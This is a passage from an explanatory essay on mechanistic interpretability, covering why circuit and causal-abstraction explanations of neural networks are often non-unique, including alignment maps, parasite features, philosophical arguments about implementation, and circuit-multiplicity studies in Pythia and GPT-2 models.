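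A gate with two inputs has four possible pairs of input values. If one pair never occurs, two different gates fit the neuron, and if two pairs never occur, four gates fit. Any gate that fits one neuron can be combined with any gate that fits another, so three neurons with one missing pair each allow eight interpretations that agree about everything that happens in the network.

An intervention can remove these duplicates by producing the missing case. On the input (1, 1), a researcher can set $h_3$ to 0, which makes $a_1$ and $a_2$ both 1. The network then outputs 1, as an OR gate would, so the XOR version is wrong about what the output neuron does in that state. Some of the 535.8 interpretations per circuit therefore exist only because the consistency test is limited to states that the network reaches by itself. In the circuit with 24 interpretations, counting each set of cut-offs once still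 leaves six.

Two circuits can also differ in location without conflicting. If a circuit passes, the same circuit with an extra connection that has no effect may pass too. Under the definition, the two count as rivals even though one contains the other. But other researchers repeated the search on similar small networks, varying the training noise and the test inputs, and found many passing circuits that did not contain one another.

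On the algorithm-first route, several mappings may fit because the same value passes through several places in the network. Suppose that one neuron computes a variable, a neuron in the next layer copies it, and the output depends only on the copy. Swapping the value at either neuron changes the output exactly as the algorithm predicts, so both locations get a perfect score. Two researchers who each report one of these locations have found two stages of the same path. We can't tell from the total how many of the 159 mappings are of this kind.

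The definition is therefore too broad to measure disagreement. A stricter one would count two explanations as conflicting only if they imply different answers to a question that both are meant to answer. The OR and XOR versions of the output neuron conflict by this standard, and an intervention shows which is correct. The OR and AND formulas don't conflict in their predictions, because each describes its own variables correctly. They conflict only if the question is which of the two sets of variables the network really uses.

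### Two pathways that each suffice

The stricter standard also strengthens an objection to counting circuits at all. If two circuits in one network each produce the behaviour, both are real and could be parts of one redundant mechanism, much as an aircraft that can fly on either of its two engines has a single propulsion system. On this view, the 85 circuits show redundancy in the network and are not competing explanations.

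The two-node system in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is a good test of this idea. Nodes A and B both copy an input $X$, which is 1 with probability $p$, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A alone, B alone and the pair explain the ordinary outputs equally well.

Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A alone and B alone are equally small. The paper proves more generally that any criterion that ignores the nodes' names, such as size or simplicity, must give these two circuits the same score, because exchanging A and B leaves the whole system unchanged. Preferring small circuits even makes matters worse, because it discards the pair, the only circuit that includes all of the redundancy.

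Interventions on single nodes change the conclusion. The table shows the output of the full network and of each circuit. A circuit responds to an intervention on its own nodes, but an intervention on a node outside it has no effect on its output, because the circuit holds that node at 0.

| Question | Full network | A alone | B alone | A and B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary output | $X$ | $X$ | $X$ | $X$ | 0 |
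| A set to 0 | $X$ | 0 | $X$ | $X$ | 0 |
| A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | $X$ | 1 | 0 |
| B set to 0 | $X$ | $X$ | 0 | $X$ | 0 |
| B set to 1 | 1 | $X$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A alone gives the wrong answer in two cases. When B is set to 1, the network always outputs 1, but the circuit still outputs $X$, which is wrong with probability $1-p$. When A is set to 0, B keeps the network working, but the circuit outputs 0, which is wrong with probability $p$. If all five questions have equal weight, the expected error of A alone is

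$$\frac{(1-p) + p}{5} = \frac{1}{5},$$

whatever the value of $p$. B alone has the same error, and the pair has none. The exact weights don't matter for this result. As long as the question about setting B to 1 has some positive weight $w$, the error of A alone is at least $w(1-p)$.

The paper generalizes part of this. If at least one admissible explanation answers every question perfectly, adding questions can rule out perfect explanations but never create new ones. Asking fewer questions therefore doesn't help a researcher who wants a unique explanation.

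The objection is correct for this system. The interventions show that both nodes belong to the mechanism, so calling A alone the mechanism is wrong. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, the follow-up on small logic networks, found something similar in trained networks. As the tasks became simpler, the networks collapsed to one causal pathway with more and more redundant circuits. The number of circuits can therefore rise while the number of pathways falls, so a count of 85 circuits is weak evidence of many mechanisms.

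The remedy worked because everyone already knew that A and B were the two pathways. In a larger network, one pathway may take over from another only in certain contexts. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, finding interventions that would reveal this is an open problem. Without such interventions, a researcher cannot tell whether a part is redundant or irrelevant.

Redundancy also explains only differences in location, but a single circuit has 535.8 interpretations on average, all of the same neurons and connections. The OR and AND formulas share all three hidden neurons, so they can't be two halves of a larger mechanism as A and B are. Interchange interventions distinguish A alone from the pair, because setting A to 1 amounts to copying its value from an input where $X$ is 1. Méloux and colleagues still found 159 algorithm-first mappings that passed this stricter test.

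### Standalone circuits and logic gates

Each of the 85 circuits passed as a standalone network, with all other neurons removed. In the two-node system, the result depends on how the other node is removed. A alone passes because the experiment sets B to 0, the one value of B that never affects the output. If a researcher instead gives B the value it has on another randomly chosen input, the output is wrong whenever $X$ is 0 and the other input is 1. This happens with probability $p(1-p)$, or 25% of the time if $p$ is one half. A alone then fails, B alone fails for the same reason, and only the pair passes, even though the test still checks only the ordinary output.

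The same choice matters in language models. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) had the model Qwen3-0.6B choose the correct capital city from two options, and selected 12 of its neurons. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong options, called the margin, by 27%. Zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. By the usual standard, the selected neurons are important for the answer.

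But when Yavuz gave the same 12 neurons the values they have on other capital questions, the margin barely changed. Their activations were nearly constant across questions, with a typical deviation of 0.12 against a typical size of 2.53. Zeroing the neurons does damage because the model depends on this steady signal, but there was no sign that the signal carries information about a particular city. Zeroing therefore suggests a role in the answer that replacing values does not confirm. In the two-node system, zeroing instead hides a dependence that replacing values exposes.

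Faithfulness scores for published circuits also depend on such details. The 2024 post *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* identifies six ways in which such experiments differ and shows, for three circuits from the literature, that the scores depend heavily on them. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven analytic choices in combination and argues that evidence for circuits does not hold up, even though each choice is defensible.

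The 85 circuits are therefore those that work when the rest of the network is switched off. Another way of removing the rest might give a smaller or larger number. The finding that explanations are not unique is more robust than the count, because the algorithm-first route leaves the whole network running and changes only the values at the proposed locations.

Admitting only logic gates, by contrast, creates the dispute over the hand-built network's output neuron, because both sides have to describe the neuron as a gate with two binary inputs. The neuron compares the sum $h_1 + h_2 - 2h_3$ with one half, and the OR and AND formulas are two ways of splitting this sum into two parts. If the admissible explanations were weighted sums with thresholds instead, researchers could report the sum itself and the dispute would not arise.

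This works only if weighted sums replace logic gates. If researchers allow both, every logic-gate explanation that passed still passes, so the total cannot fall. Replacing the gates also loses most of the simplification, because the weighted sum repeats the neuron's weights. The result is still easy to follow for three hidden neurons, but not for a language model.

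## Explanations flexible enough to fit any network

The more freedom researchers have in mapping an explanation's variables to parts of a network, the easier it is to make the explanation pass a test. With no limits on the mapping, almost any algorithm can pass as an explanation of almost any network, so passing the test is no evidence about what the network does. Philosophers encountered this problem long before large neural networks existed.

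### Rocks, walls and finite automata

Bertrand Russell argued in 1927 that physics gives us knowledge only of the structure of the physical world, meaning how its parts are related and not what they are like in themselves. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928, in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, that this would be almost no knowledge at all. In logic, any set of ordered pairs is a relation. Given three stones, the pairs (first, second), (second, third) and (first, third) define a relation that orders them, and other sets of pairs give the same stones any other structure that three things can have. The claim that the world has a certain structure therefore implies only that it contains enough things. To claim more, Russell would have to specify which relations are real or important, which requires knowing more than structure.

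Hilary Putnam argued similarly about computation in *Representation and Reality* (1988), claiming that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton that takes no input. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Suppose one alternates between states A and B. A rock lying in the sun passes through four physical states in four minutes, $s_1$ to $s_4$, all slightly different because its surroundings keep affecting it. If A means "$s_1$ or $s_3$" and B means "$s_2$ or $s_4$", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, like the automaton. In John Searle's version, the best known, the wall behind him implements the word processor WordStar because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matches the program's structure. Searle concluded that observers ascribe computation to objects and that it is not a physical property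 of them.

David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock actually did. An automaton's rule that state B follows state A also applies to situations that never arose, such as a cloudy day, and an implementation must follow the rule in these counterfactual situations too. Chalmers found this requirement too weak on its own, because a rock containing a reliable clock and a dial would still implement every automaton that takes no inputs. He therefore also required a complex state to have several components, each in its own part of the physical system, with the right causal links between them.

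Interchange interventions seem to meet both requirements. They compare network and algorithm under changes that never happen in an ordinary run, and in their original form they give each variable its own neurons. But when variables are spread over many neurons, researchers first convert a layer's activations into new coordinates and then give each variable its own coordinates. The conversion function is called an *alignment map*, written $\phi$. It has to be reversible so that researchers can swap a coordinate and convert the result back into activations. If they may use any reversible function, they regain much of the freedom that Chalmers removed.

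### A mapping worked by hand

A simple example is a network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, whose task is to repeat the first one. Its two hidden neurons copy the inputs, so $h_1 = x_1$ and $h_2 = x_2$, and it outputs 1 if $h_1$ is above one half. The second input does not affect the output.

A needlessly complicated algorithm does the same task by storing $V = x_1 \oplus x_2$, where $\oplus$ is XOR, and then outputting $V \oplus x_2$, which equals $x_1$. We can map this algorithm onto the network by defining the coordinates $z_1 = h_1 \oplus h_2$ and $z_2 = h_2$ and assigning $V$ to $z_1$.

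| Inputs | $h_1, h_2$ | $z_1, z_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |

This map exchanges the points (0, 1) and (1, 1). If it leaves every other point where it is, it is reversible.

If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (0, 0), replacing the base's $z_1$ with the source's gives the coordinates (0, 1). These correspond to the activations (1, 1), so the network outputs 1. The algorithm takes $V = 0$ from the source and $x_2 = 1$ from the base, and also outputs 1. In general, converting the coordinates back to activations sets $h_1$ to the source's $V$ XOR the base's $x_2$, which the network then outputs. The network therefore agrees with the algorithm on all 16 swaps, and the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%.

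The researcher performs the XOR when converting the coordinates back into activations, and the network only reads off the result.

No linear map achieves this score. After a swap of one linear coordinate with base (0, 0), the first neuron's activation is $a s_1 + c s_2$, where $(s_1, s_2)$ is the source and $a$ and $c$ are constants that depend on the map. The algorithm outputs 1 for the sources (1, 0) and (0, 1), so $a$ and $c$ must both be above one half. Their sum is therefore above 1, so the network also outputs 1 for the source (1, 1), but the algorithm outputs 0.

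### The general theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this trick works for practically any network. Given a network and any algorithm for the same task, some alignment map makes the two agree on every interchange intervention, including swaps of several variables at once, provided that:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
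2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output, without a tie.
4. The network is wide and deep enough to give each variable of the algorithm a neuron in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption is the least obvious, since a layer could easily give two different inputs the same activations. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, satisfy it with probability 1 when their weights are still random, if activations are exact real numbers. They also compared the activations for 1,280,000 inputs in a small trained network and found no two alike. The third assumption can fail in language models with large vocabularies,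 though apparently it rarely does.

The proof constructs the map one layer at a time. In each layer, it starts with the activations that the network can reach before any intervention there. There are only countably many of these but uncountably many real numbers, so the map can give each activation a list of coordinates, each of which identifies the whole input on its own. The coordinate assigned to a variable is then enough to work out that variable's value, and the spare coordinate contains everything about the base.

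A swap now combines one coordinate from the source with the remaining coordinates from the base. In most cases, no input produces this combination, so the map can still convert it into any unused activations. The combination determines what the algorithm would output after the swap. By the third assumption, some activations in this layer make the network give that output, and because networks are continuous functions, so do all activations close enough to them. Each combination therefore has uncountably many candidates, and since there are only countably many combinations, the map can convert each one into a different candidate. The network then gives the required output after every swap.

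The alignment map is in effect a lookup table. To build it, one has to run the algorithm on every swap and find activations that produce the algorithm's answer, so it is unsurprising that the network's outputs match the algorithm's. The swaps do test counterfactuals, as Chalmers required, but the map already contains their outcomes. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting and note that the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples.

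### What learned maps can fit

Sutter and colleagues tested whether such maps can be learned, using a small network that receives two pairs of vectors. The network should answer "yes" when the vectors match in both pairs or in neither, and it is right more than 99% of the time. They compared three kinds of alignment map: one that leaves the neurons unchanged, a linear map, and a reversible neural network that can represent complicated non-linear functions.

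One candidate algorithm stores whether each pair is equal, and another stores this only for the first pair. With linear maps, the IIA of both fell sharply in the third layer, which would suggest that the variables are easier to find earlier in the network. With non-linear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so this apparent difference between layers disappeared. Non-linear maps also reached over 80% IIA for the first algorithm in a network with random weights.

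A third algorithm copies the first vector and does everything else in one step. Its IIA stayed at about 50% with all three kinds of map, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists. The non-linear map could fit 1,000 training swaps with over 99% accuracy, but never exceeded 55% on the full training set of 1,280,000. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the map probably lacked the capacity for such a complicated function. So in theory a map can fit any algorithm to any network, but researchers have only partly achieved this with the maps they have trained.

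The second set of experiments used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In the task, a sentence introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and ends with Kristi giving something to someone, so the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Only the two larger models learned this task, but with non-linear maps, untrained models of all sizes reached an IIA of 100%. In the 410-million-parameter model, the most complex map scored nearly 100% at every stage of training, even though the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment with five other versions of this model and found no good map for one of them, possibly because they had not tuned the map's training.

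An untrained model violates the theorem's fifth assumption, but this need not prevent a perfect score, because the model's wrong answers to ordinary sentences hardly affect the score. A swap between two different inputs usually creates activations that neither input produces, and the map determines what those activations are. Pairs in which base and source are the same sentence would reveal the wrong answers, because the swap then changes nothing and the model gives its usual answer.

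Another check is to use test sentences with names that were absent from the map's training data. When Sutter and colleagues did this, they found no map that worked for the untrained model. For the trained model, non-linear maps still scored perfectly and linear maps scored reasonably high. The maps for the untrained model had apparently learned facts about particular names.

### Limiting the maps to linear ones

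A linear map cannot work as a lookup table because it has too few adjustable numbers. A rotation of a 16-neuron layer has 120, and the same 120 must work for every swap. Moving a linear coordinate by a given amount also changes the activations by the same amount for every input, which is why the two-neuron example had no linear solution.

The best evidence that this limit helps comes from networks whose algorithm is known in advance. The expressions "($a$ and $b$) or ($b$ and $c$)" and "$b$ and ($a$ or $c$)" are always equal, but computing them takes different intermediate steps. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to hold the intermediate values of the first expression in certain neurons, and another to do the same for the second. With linear maps, the algorithm each network was trained to use scored about 100% in the relevant layer, while the other algorithm scored only about 75%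 in one network and 65% in the other. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored almost perfectly in both networks, so the scores no longer showed which algorithm a network had been trained to use.

The limit is justified only if networks store variables in linear coordinates, an assumption known as the *linear representation hypothesis*. Much interpretability research relies on it, but networks compute non-linear functions, and nothing in their design forces them to store information linearly. Some studies report that recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, store sequences non-linearly. A low score from a linear map could therefore mean either that the variable is absent or that the network stores it non-linearly. A more flexible map might detect a variable stored non-linearly, but it might also fit one that isn't there.

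Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear map's score rose with the model's performance during training, while the most complex map scored well throughout. This inclines them towards the linear hypothesis, but they say they cannot formalise the intuition. The linear map's score was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so part of the score may come from the map itself, even when the map is linear.

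Requiring linear maps also doesn't rule out every rival explanation. In the hand-built XOR network, the variables of the OR and AND formulas were all sums and differences of neurons, apart from a constant, so both formulas pass with linear maps.

### Comparing with an untrained network

Other methods besides alignment maps also produce explanations for networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar findings for most of the field's standard tools. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a decision, can look just as plausible after the network's weights are randomized. Probes read properties of words from random activations with high accuracy, and sparse autoencoders find seemingly interpretable features in random transformers. The exhaustive searches of small networks also found many incompatible explanations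 for random ones.

The paper also includes a small demonstration with BERT, a language model, with its weights set at random. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and looked for activations that correlated with whether the review was positive. Many correlations passed the usual threshold for significance because the researchers deliberately did not correct for the number of comparisons. That correction would remove the correlations. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance, but for a different reason. A random network scrambles its input without erasing it, so words such as "awful" still leave traces that a probe can learn to recognize.

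One remedy is to apply the same method to a copy of the network with random weights and see how much better the trained network does. For probes, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that this comparison removes some false discoveries and makes many of the remaining effects much smaller. Researchers can also randomize only one block of the network or use a copy from an early stage of training. Each control addresses a different question about where a result comes from.

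If the trained network scores clearly higher than the random copy, the result can't be due only to the method, the architecture and the data. But the paper calls this a low bar. A probe may beat the control on a property that training made easier to read but that the network never uses. Several incompatible explanations may also beat the control, and the comparison gives no reason to prefer one of them.

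Failing the comparison doesn't show that an explanation is false, either. The most complex maps score nearly 100% on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model both before and after training, so their score is no evidence that the trained model stores who is giving. The trained model may still store this information, since it solves the task.

### Dormant pathways and parasite features

A dispute from 2023 and 2024 concerned linear maps. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, described how a swap can change a network's output through a pathway that is normally inactive. Let $u$ be a direction in a layer's activations that separates two groups of inputs but has no effect on the output. Let $w$ be a direction at right angles to it that would affect the output but is *dormant*, meaning that it doesn't vary between these inputs. Now suppose a researcher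 swaps the coordinate along the direction halfway between them, $v = (u+w)/\sqrt{2}$. If base and source differ by $\Delta$ along $u$ and not at all along $w$, the new activations are

$$h' = h_b + \big(v \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big)\,v = h_b + \tfrac{\Delta}{2}\,(u + w).$$

The swap converts half of the difference along $u$ into a change along $w$, which changes the output. The direction $u$ has no effect on the output and $w$ carries no information about the inputs, yet the swap makes it look as if the network uses the property that separates the two groups. Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion.

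Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al.* They argued that a network may well store a variable in a direction that lies partly among those that later layers ignore. Swapping the genuine variable would then also change some activations that have no effect, so changing such activations doesn't by itself make an explanation false. They also argued that the illusions might result from particular ways of evaluating swaps.

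*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shifts the objection from ignored directions to unrelated ones. Its example is an algorithm that uses a singular verb if the subject is masculine and a plural verb if it is feminine, which no competent speaker of English does. Suppose we give a language model that handles verbs correctly an extra neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. By the formula above with $\Delta = 2$, swapping the coordinate along the direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls verb number moves the activations by 1 along the number direction, so gender seems to control the verb.

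They call such a combination a *parasite feature*. It links a direction that separates the inputs with a causally independent direction that steers the output. The model may use both directions, but for different purposes, so neither needs to be dormant or ignored. The illusions that Makelov and colleagues described are a special case.

With a rotation, the shift along the steering direction is at most half the difference between the two groups, which may be too small to change the output. Other invertible linear maps can stretch it by any factor $\lambda$. A swap between groups then has to move the activations far enough to change the output, and a swap within a group must not change it. Let $G$ be the smallest difference between the groups along the separating direction and $r$ the largest difference within a group. Let $D$ be the longest distance that any activation may have to travel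 along the steering direction to change the output, and $m$ the shortest distance from any activation to a threshold. A suitable stretch must satisfy

$$\frac{D}{G} < \lambda < \frac{m}{r},$$

so one exists whenever $m/r$ is greater than $D/G$. This is the main condition in the paper's theorem for linear maps. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

Sutter and colleagues found a parasite feature in Pythia-1b, a model with about a billion parameters, without adding any neurons. The feature made gender control the verb. They used a rotation followed by a linear map of just two coordinates, and this worked on sentences outside its training set. Rotations alone had a weaker effect.

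The second case is more worrying because the explanation was plausible. To add 27 and 64, people carry a one from the units to the tens, and a published benchmark proposed that language models store such a carry variable. If they do, replacing its value with the "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations fail to produce this change in Llama-3.1-8B, which adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly, but the slightly more flexible map succeeds.

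Sutter and colleagues then moved the activations to many points in the map's two coordinates and recorded the answers. Whether a sum involves a carry varied along one diagonal, while the change to the answer varied along the perpendicular diagonal. For a genuine feature, subject-verb number agreement, the two directions could line up. Sutter and colleagues could also use the carry signal to change answers by amounts other than 10, which a real carry would never do. When they removed both coordinates, accuracy on ordinary sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random coordinates left it at 99.12% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13 points, so the drop is small but larger than is typical for a random pair. This result is strong evidence but not proof, because a model can compensate for a missing part.

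A comparison with a random copy would probably not catch such cases, because a parasite feature needs a direction that steers the output in the right way, and a network usually acquires one by learning a task. The definition also depends on the two directions being "causally independent", a term the paper defines only informally. The paper suggests two signs of independence: the properties are unrelated in the training data, or the directions don't interact inside the model. The first sign requires someone to judge which properties are related. That is easy for gender and verb number, but harder for the intermediate steps of an unfamiliar computation.

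### Which mappings count as implementation

Defenders of causal abstraction need to specify which mappings matter, just as Russell needed to specify which relations matter after Newman's argument. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, base their account of implementation on causal abstraction and argue that such questions are best explored in connection with generalization and prediction. This suggests that a mapping is credible if it correctly predicts cases that were not used to choose it.

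That standard handles the lookup table well. Building the table requires knowing the algorithm's answer for each swap in advance, so the table predicts nothing, and the maps for untrained Pythia models did fail on new names. The standard also doesn't require maps to be linear. A non-linear map that keeps working on new inputs could count as evidence of a variable that linear maps miss, and the trained Pythia model's perfect score on new names might be such evidence.

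Parasite features are harder to exclude because they generalize to new sentences, so researchers have to test other kinds of predictions. The gender explanation fails a simple test, because the model follows "the woman" with a singular verb when there is no intervention. The carry explanation passes the same kind of test, because the model adds correctly without intervention. The evidence against it comes from the removal experiment, the geometry of the two directions, and the finding that researchers can make the same signal add the wrong amount.

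## Whether language models show many mechanisms or many descriptions of one

A language model has too many parts for anyone to list all its circuits, as Méloux and colleagues did for a small network. Researchers instead search for circuits several times, with different inputs or settings, and compare the results. The circuits they find often share few connections, where a connection means that one component, such as an attention head, takes another's output as input. On the *deflationary* reading, this variety comes from the search, and the circuits are interchangeable descriptions of one mechanism. On the opposing reading, at least some of the circuits are separate mechanisms.

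A model could have separate mechanisms for different kinds of input, or several complete mechanisms that all work on every input. These possibilities predict different results:

| Experiment | One mechanism | A mechanism for each kind of input | Several complete mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a circuit on a new kind of input | It works | It fails | It works |
| Swap activations between kinds of input | The output follows the swap | The output often goes wrong | The output follows the swap |
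| Remove one circuit from the model | The behaviour stops | The behaviour stops for one kind of input | The behaviour continues |

Running circuits on new inputs therefore can't distinguish one mechanism from several complete ones. Removing a circuit can.

### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the task the same and varies how common the words are. The model reads five random words, a sixth word, ten distracting words and then the first five again, and should continue with the sixth. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt come from a single frequency band, defined by how often words occur in the model's training text. The bands are matched for word length, and a fifth condition mixes them.

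The researchers used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Their search method, ACDC, removes a connection if replacing its value with one from a corrupted prompt hardly changes the model's output. They ran it three times for each model and condition, with new prompts each time, which gave 75 circuits.

The circuits depend on word frequency. In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency band share an average of 38.5% of their combined connections, compared with 36.6% for two circuits from different bands. Across all five models, the gap ranges from 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points and is statistically reliable in each. Circuits for rare words are also bigger in the four larger models. These differences alone don't establish that the models process rare words by a separate mechanism.

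To test this, Makou and colleagues took the connections that occur in all five conditions, which they call the universal core, and added the connections specific to one condition. They then compared the gains:

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain in accuracy on the other conditions}}{\text{gain in accuracy on the condition itself}}.$$

A transfer efficiency near 100% means that the added connections help all conditions about equally. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the condition itself and by 73.3 on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97%. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by one point. The smallest model had the lowest transfer efficiency, 81%.

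The size of these gains is puzzling. In every model, the gain equals the gap between the core and the full circuit, yet the paper also reports that connections specific to one condition add almost nothing once those common to most conditions are present. Perhaps either set of connections can replace the other. Or the test may have added everything in the circuit outside the core, in which case it measured only how well whole circuits transfer.

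The universal core alone reaches 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model, but only 14% in the largest. Adding connections that occur in at least three of the five conditions recovers at least 99% of the full circuit's performance in every model above 70 million parameters. The universal core contains much of a known copying mechanism, in which one attention head marks each word with the word before it and a second, called an induction head, uses these marks to find the earlier passage and copy the next word.

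Repeating the search within one band also changed the circuit. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three runs. But each circuit was about as accurate on the prompts from another run as on those from its own run.

The swap interventions replaced the activations at the last position of a prompt with those from a prompt in another band. Above 70 million parameters, the output followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time, and results for swaps within a band and between bands differed by at most 0.4 points. But these figures come from the layer where swaps worked best, which was layer 21 of 24 in the largest model. By then the model has probably found the word to copy. The swaps are good evidence that the model stores its answer in the same form for rare and common words, but weaker evidence that it finds the answer by the same steps.

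Removing a circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases and to less than half a percent in the other six. The remaining connections therefore don't contain a second complete copying mechanism.

### What these tests could miss

Finding no difference means little if the tests could not have detected one. Makou and colleagues therefore built a task in which the first token of the prompt determines whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorized table. They trained ten small networks on it, and seven learned both rules. In six of these, switching off attention heads disrupted copying, while switching off the other blocks disrupted the memorized answers, which showed that these networks had two mechanisms. The tests detected both mechanisms in all six. Circuits for different rules shared 21% of their connections, compared with 79% for repeated searches on the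 same rule, and transfer efficiency between rules was about zero. This is a strong check, although two mechanisms in a large language model may be harder to separate than two that researchers built in.

The transfer tests could reliably detect an advantage only if it was at least about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. They found a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points for each circuit's own condition. Makou and colleagues attribute this advantage to their method of removing connections, because it disappeared when they set the removed connections to zero. But in the three larger models, zeroing left accuracy near chance, so there was little to compare. When they used average values instead of zeros, the advantage in those models was about 5 to 7 points, which was larger than before but not statistically significant. These results exclude a large specialized mechanism for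 rare words, but a small one remains possible.

The scores also depend on what counts as part of a circuit. Most studies keep all outgoing connections of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. Under this coarser evaluation, the universal core's accuracy rises by 22 points in the smallest model and by 85 points in the largest. An incomplete circuit can therefore look almost perfect, and differences between circuits are hard to see.

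A second experiment, on choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject, supports the main result. The circuits again differed in structure but transferred with efficiencies of 94% to 99%. In one of the five models, circuits had a small but statistically significant advantage on their own band. Circuits for rare words were no longer consistently larger, so that difference in size seems specific to copying.

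Both tasks are simple, which matters because *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* found that small networks collapse to one causal pathway as their tasks become simpler. Makou and colleagues also claim less than their title suggests. They consider it established that searches are unstable and that several small circuits can perform the same function. Their results are consistent with several independent pathways in the model, but they do not claim to have shown that these exist.

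### Circuits that hardly overlap

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, make the strongest case for several complete mechanisms. They studied GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". The model is correct if it gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John". They searched for a small circuit that performs the task with all other connections set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first.

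Chen and colleagues found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that were both right every time. The circuits share only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the distinct connections in the two combined. The researchers also found a circuit with just three connections, and could still find good circuits after removing any one of the three. They conclude that several mechanisms coexist in normal operation, unlike backup components, which take over only after damage.

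The removal results count against this conclusion. With the first circuit removed, GPT-2's accuracy was 46%, slightly worse than guessing, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's connections were still in place. Removing the second circuit had the same effect. If each circuit were an independent mechanism in the intact model, the remaining one should still have produced the behaviour. Either the 96 common connections are essential to both circuits, or each circuit works only when the rest of the model is off.

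Yavuz studied smaller groups of components and tested every subset of them. The models answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to the answer, Scar. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from the first-step question into the full question made three small models prefer the intermediate answer, such as Simba, in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, two non-overlapping sets of neurons each had this effect.

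Simple addition explains most of the pattern in these sets, though they may look like rival mechanisms. The model prefers Scar by some margin $m_0$, and its preference changes once the neurons together shift the margin by more than $m_0$. If the neurons' effects add, two separate sets can each change the preference only when their combined shift exceeds $2m_0$. Separate sets should therefore be common when the margin is small, and they existed in 13 of 15 cases with a margin below 4 but in only 4 of 13 above it. The neurons' effects were also close to additive, so the two sets look like parts of a single sum. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the comparison needs repeating on new questions.

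The best evidence for separate mechanisms comes from circuits that fail to transfer. When *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for variants of the same task, each circuit worked on the other's inputs in only 43 of 136 pairs. We wouldn't expect this if the circuits were different descriptions of one mechanism. Successful transfer can be uninformative if the circuits consist of parts that the model uses for everything. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of whole components are largely the same for unrelated tasks, and removing one task's circuit damages another task about as much as removing its own. Circuits of single neurons are specific to a task but vary from one example to the next. The copying study helps to answer the worry about shared parts, because the circuits in its networks with two known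 mechanisms failed to transfer between rules.

### Feature lists that change with the starting weights

Sparse autoencoders raise the same question about features. Anyone who hopes to list all the features a model uses would want two autoencoders trained on the same activations to produce the same dictionary, or list of features. In 2024, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* reported that its training runs were robust to the random seed, which determines the starting weights.

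Larger dictionaries were less consistent. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-160M, each with a dictionary of 32,768 features. Both were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. Each feature has one direction for detecting it in the activations and another for writing it back. Paulo and Belrose matched the features of the two dictionaries separately by each type of direction, choosing the pairs with the highest average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (identical directions have 1).

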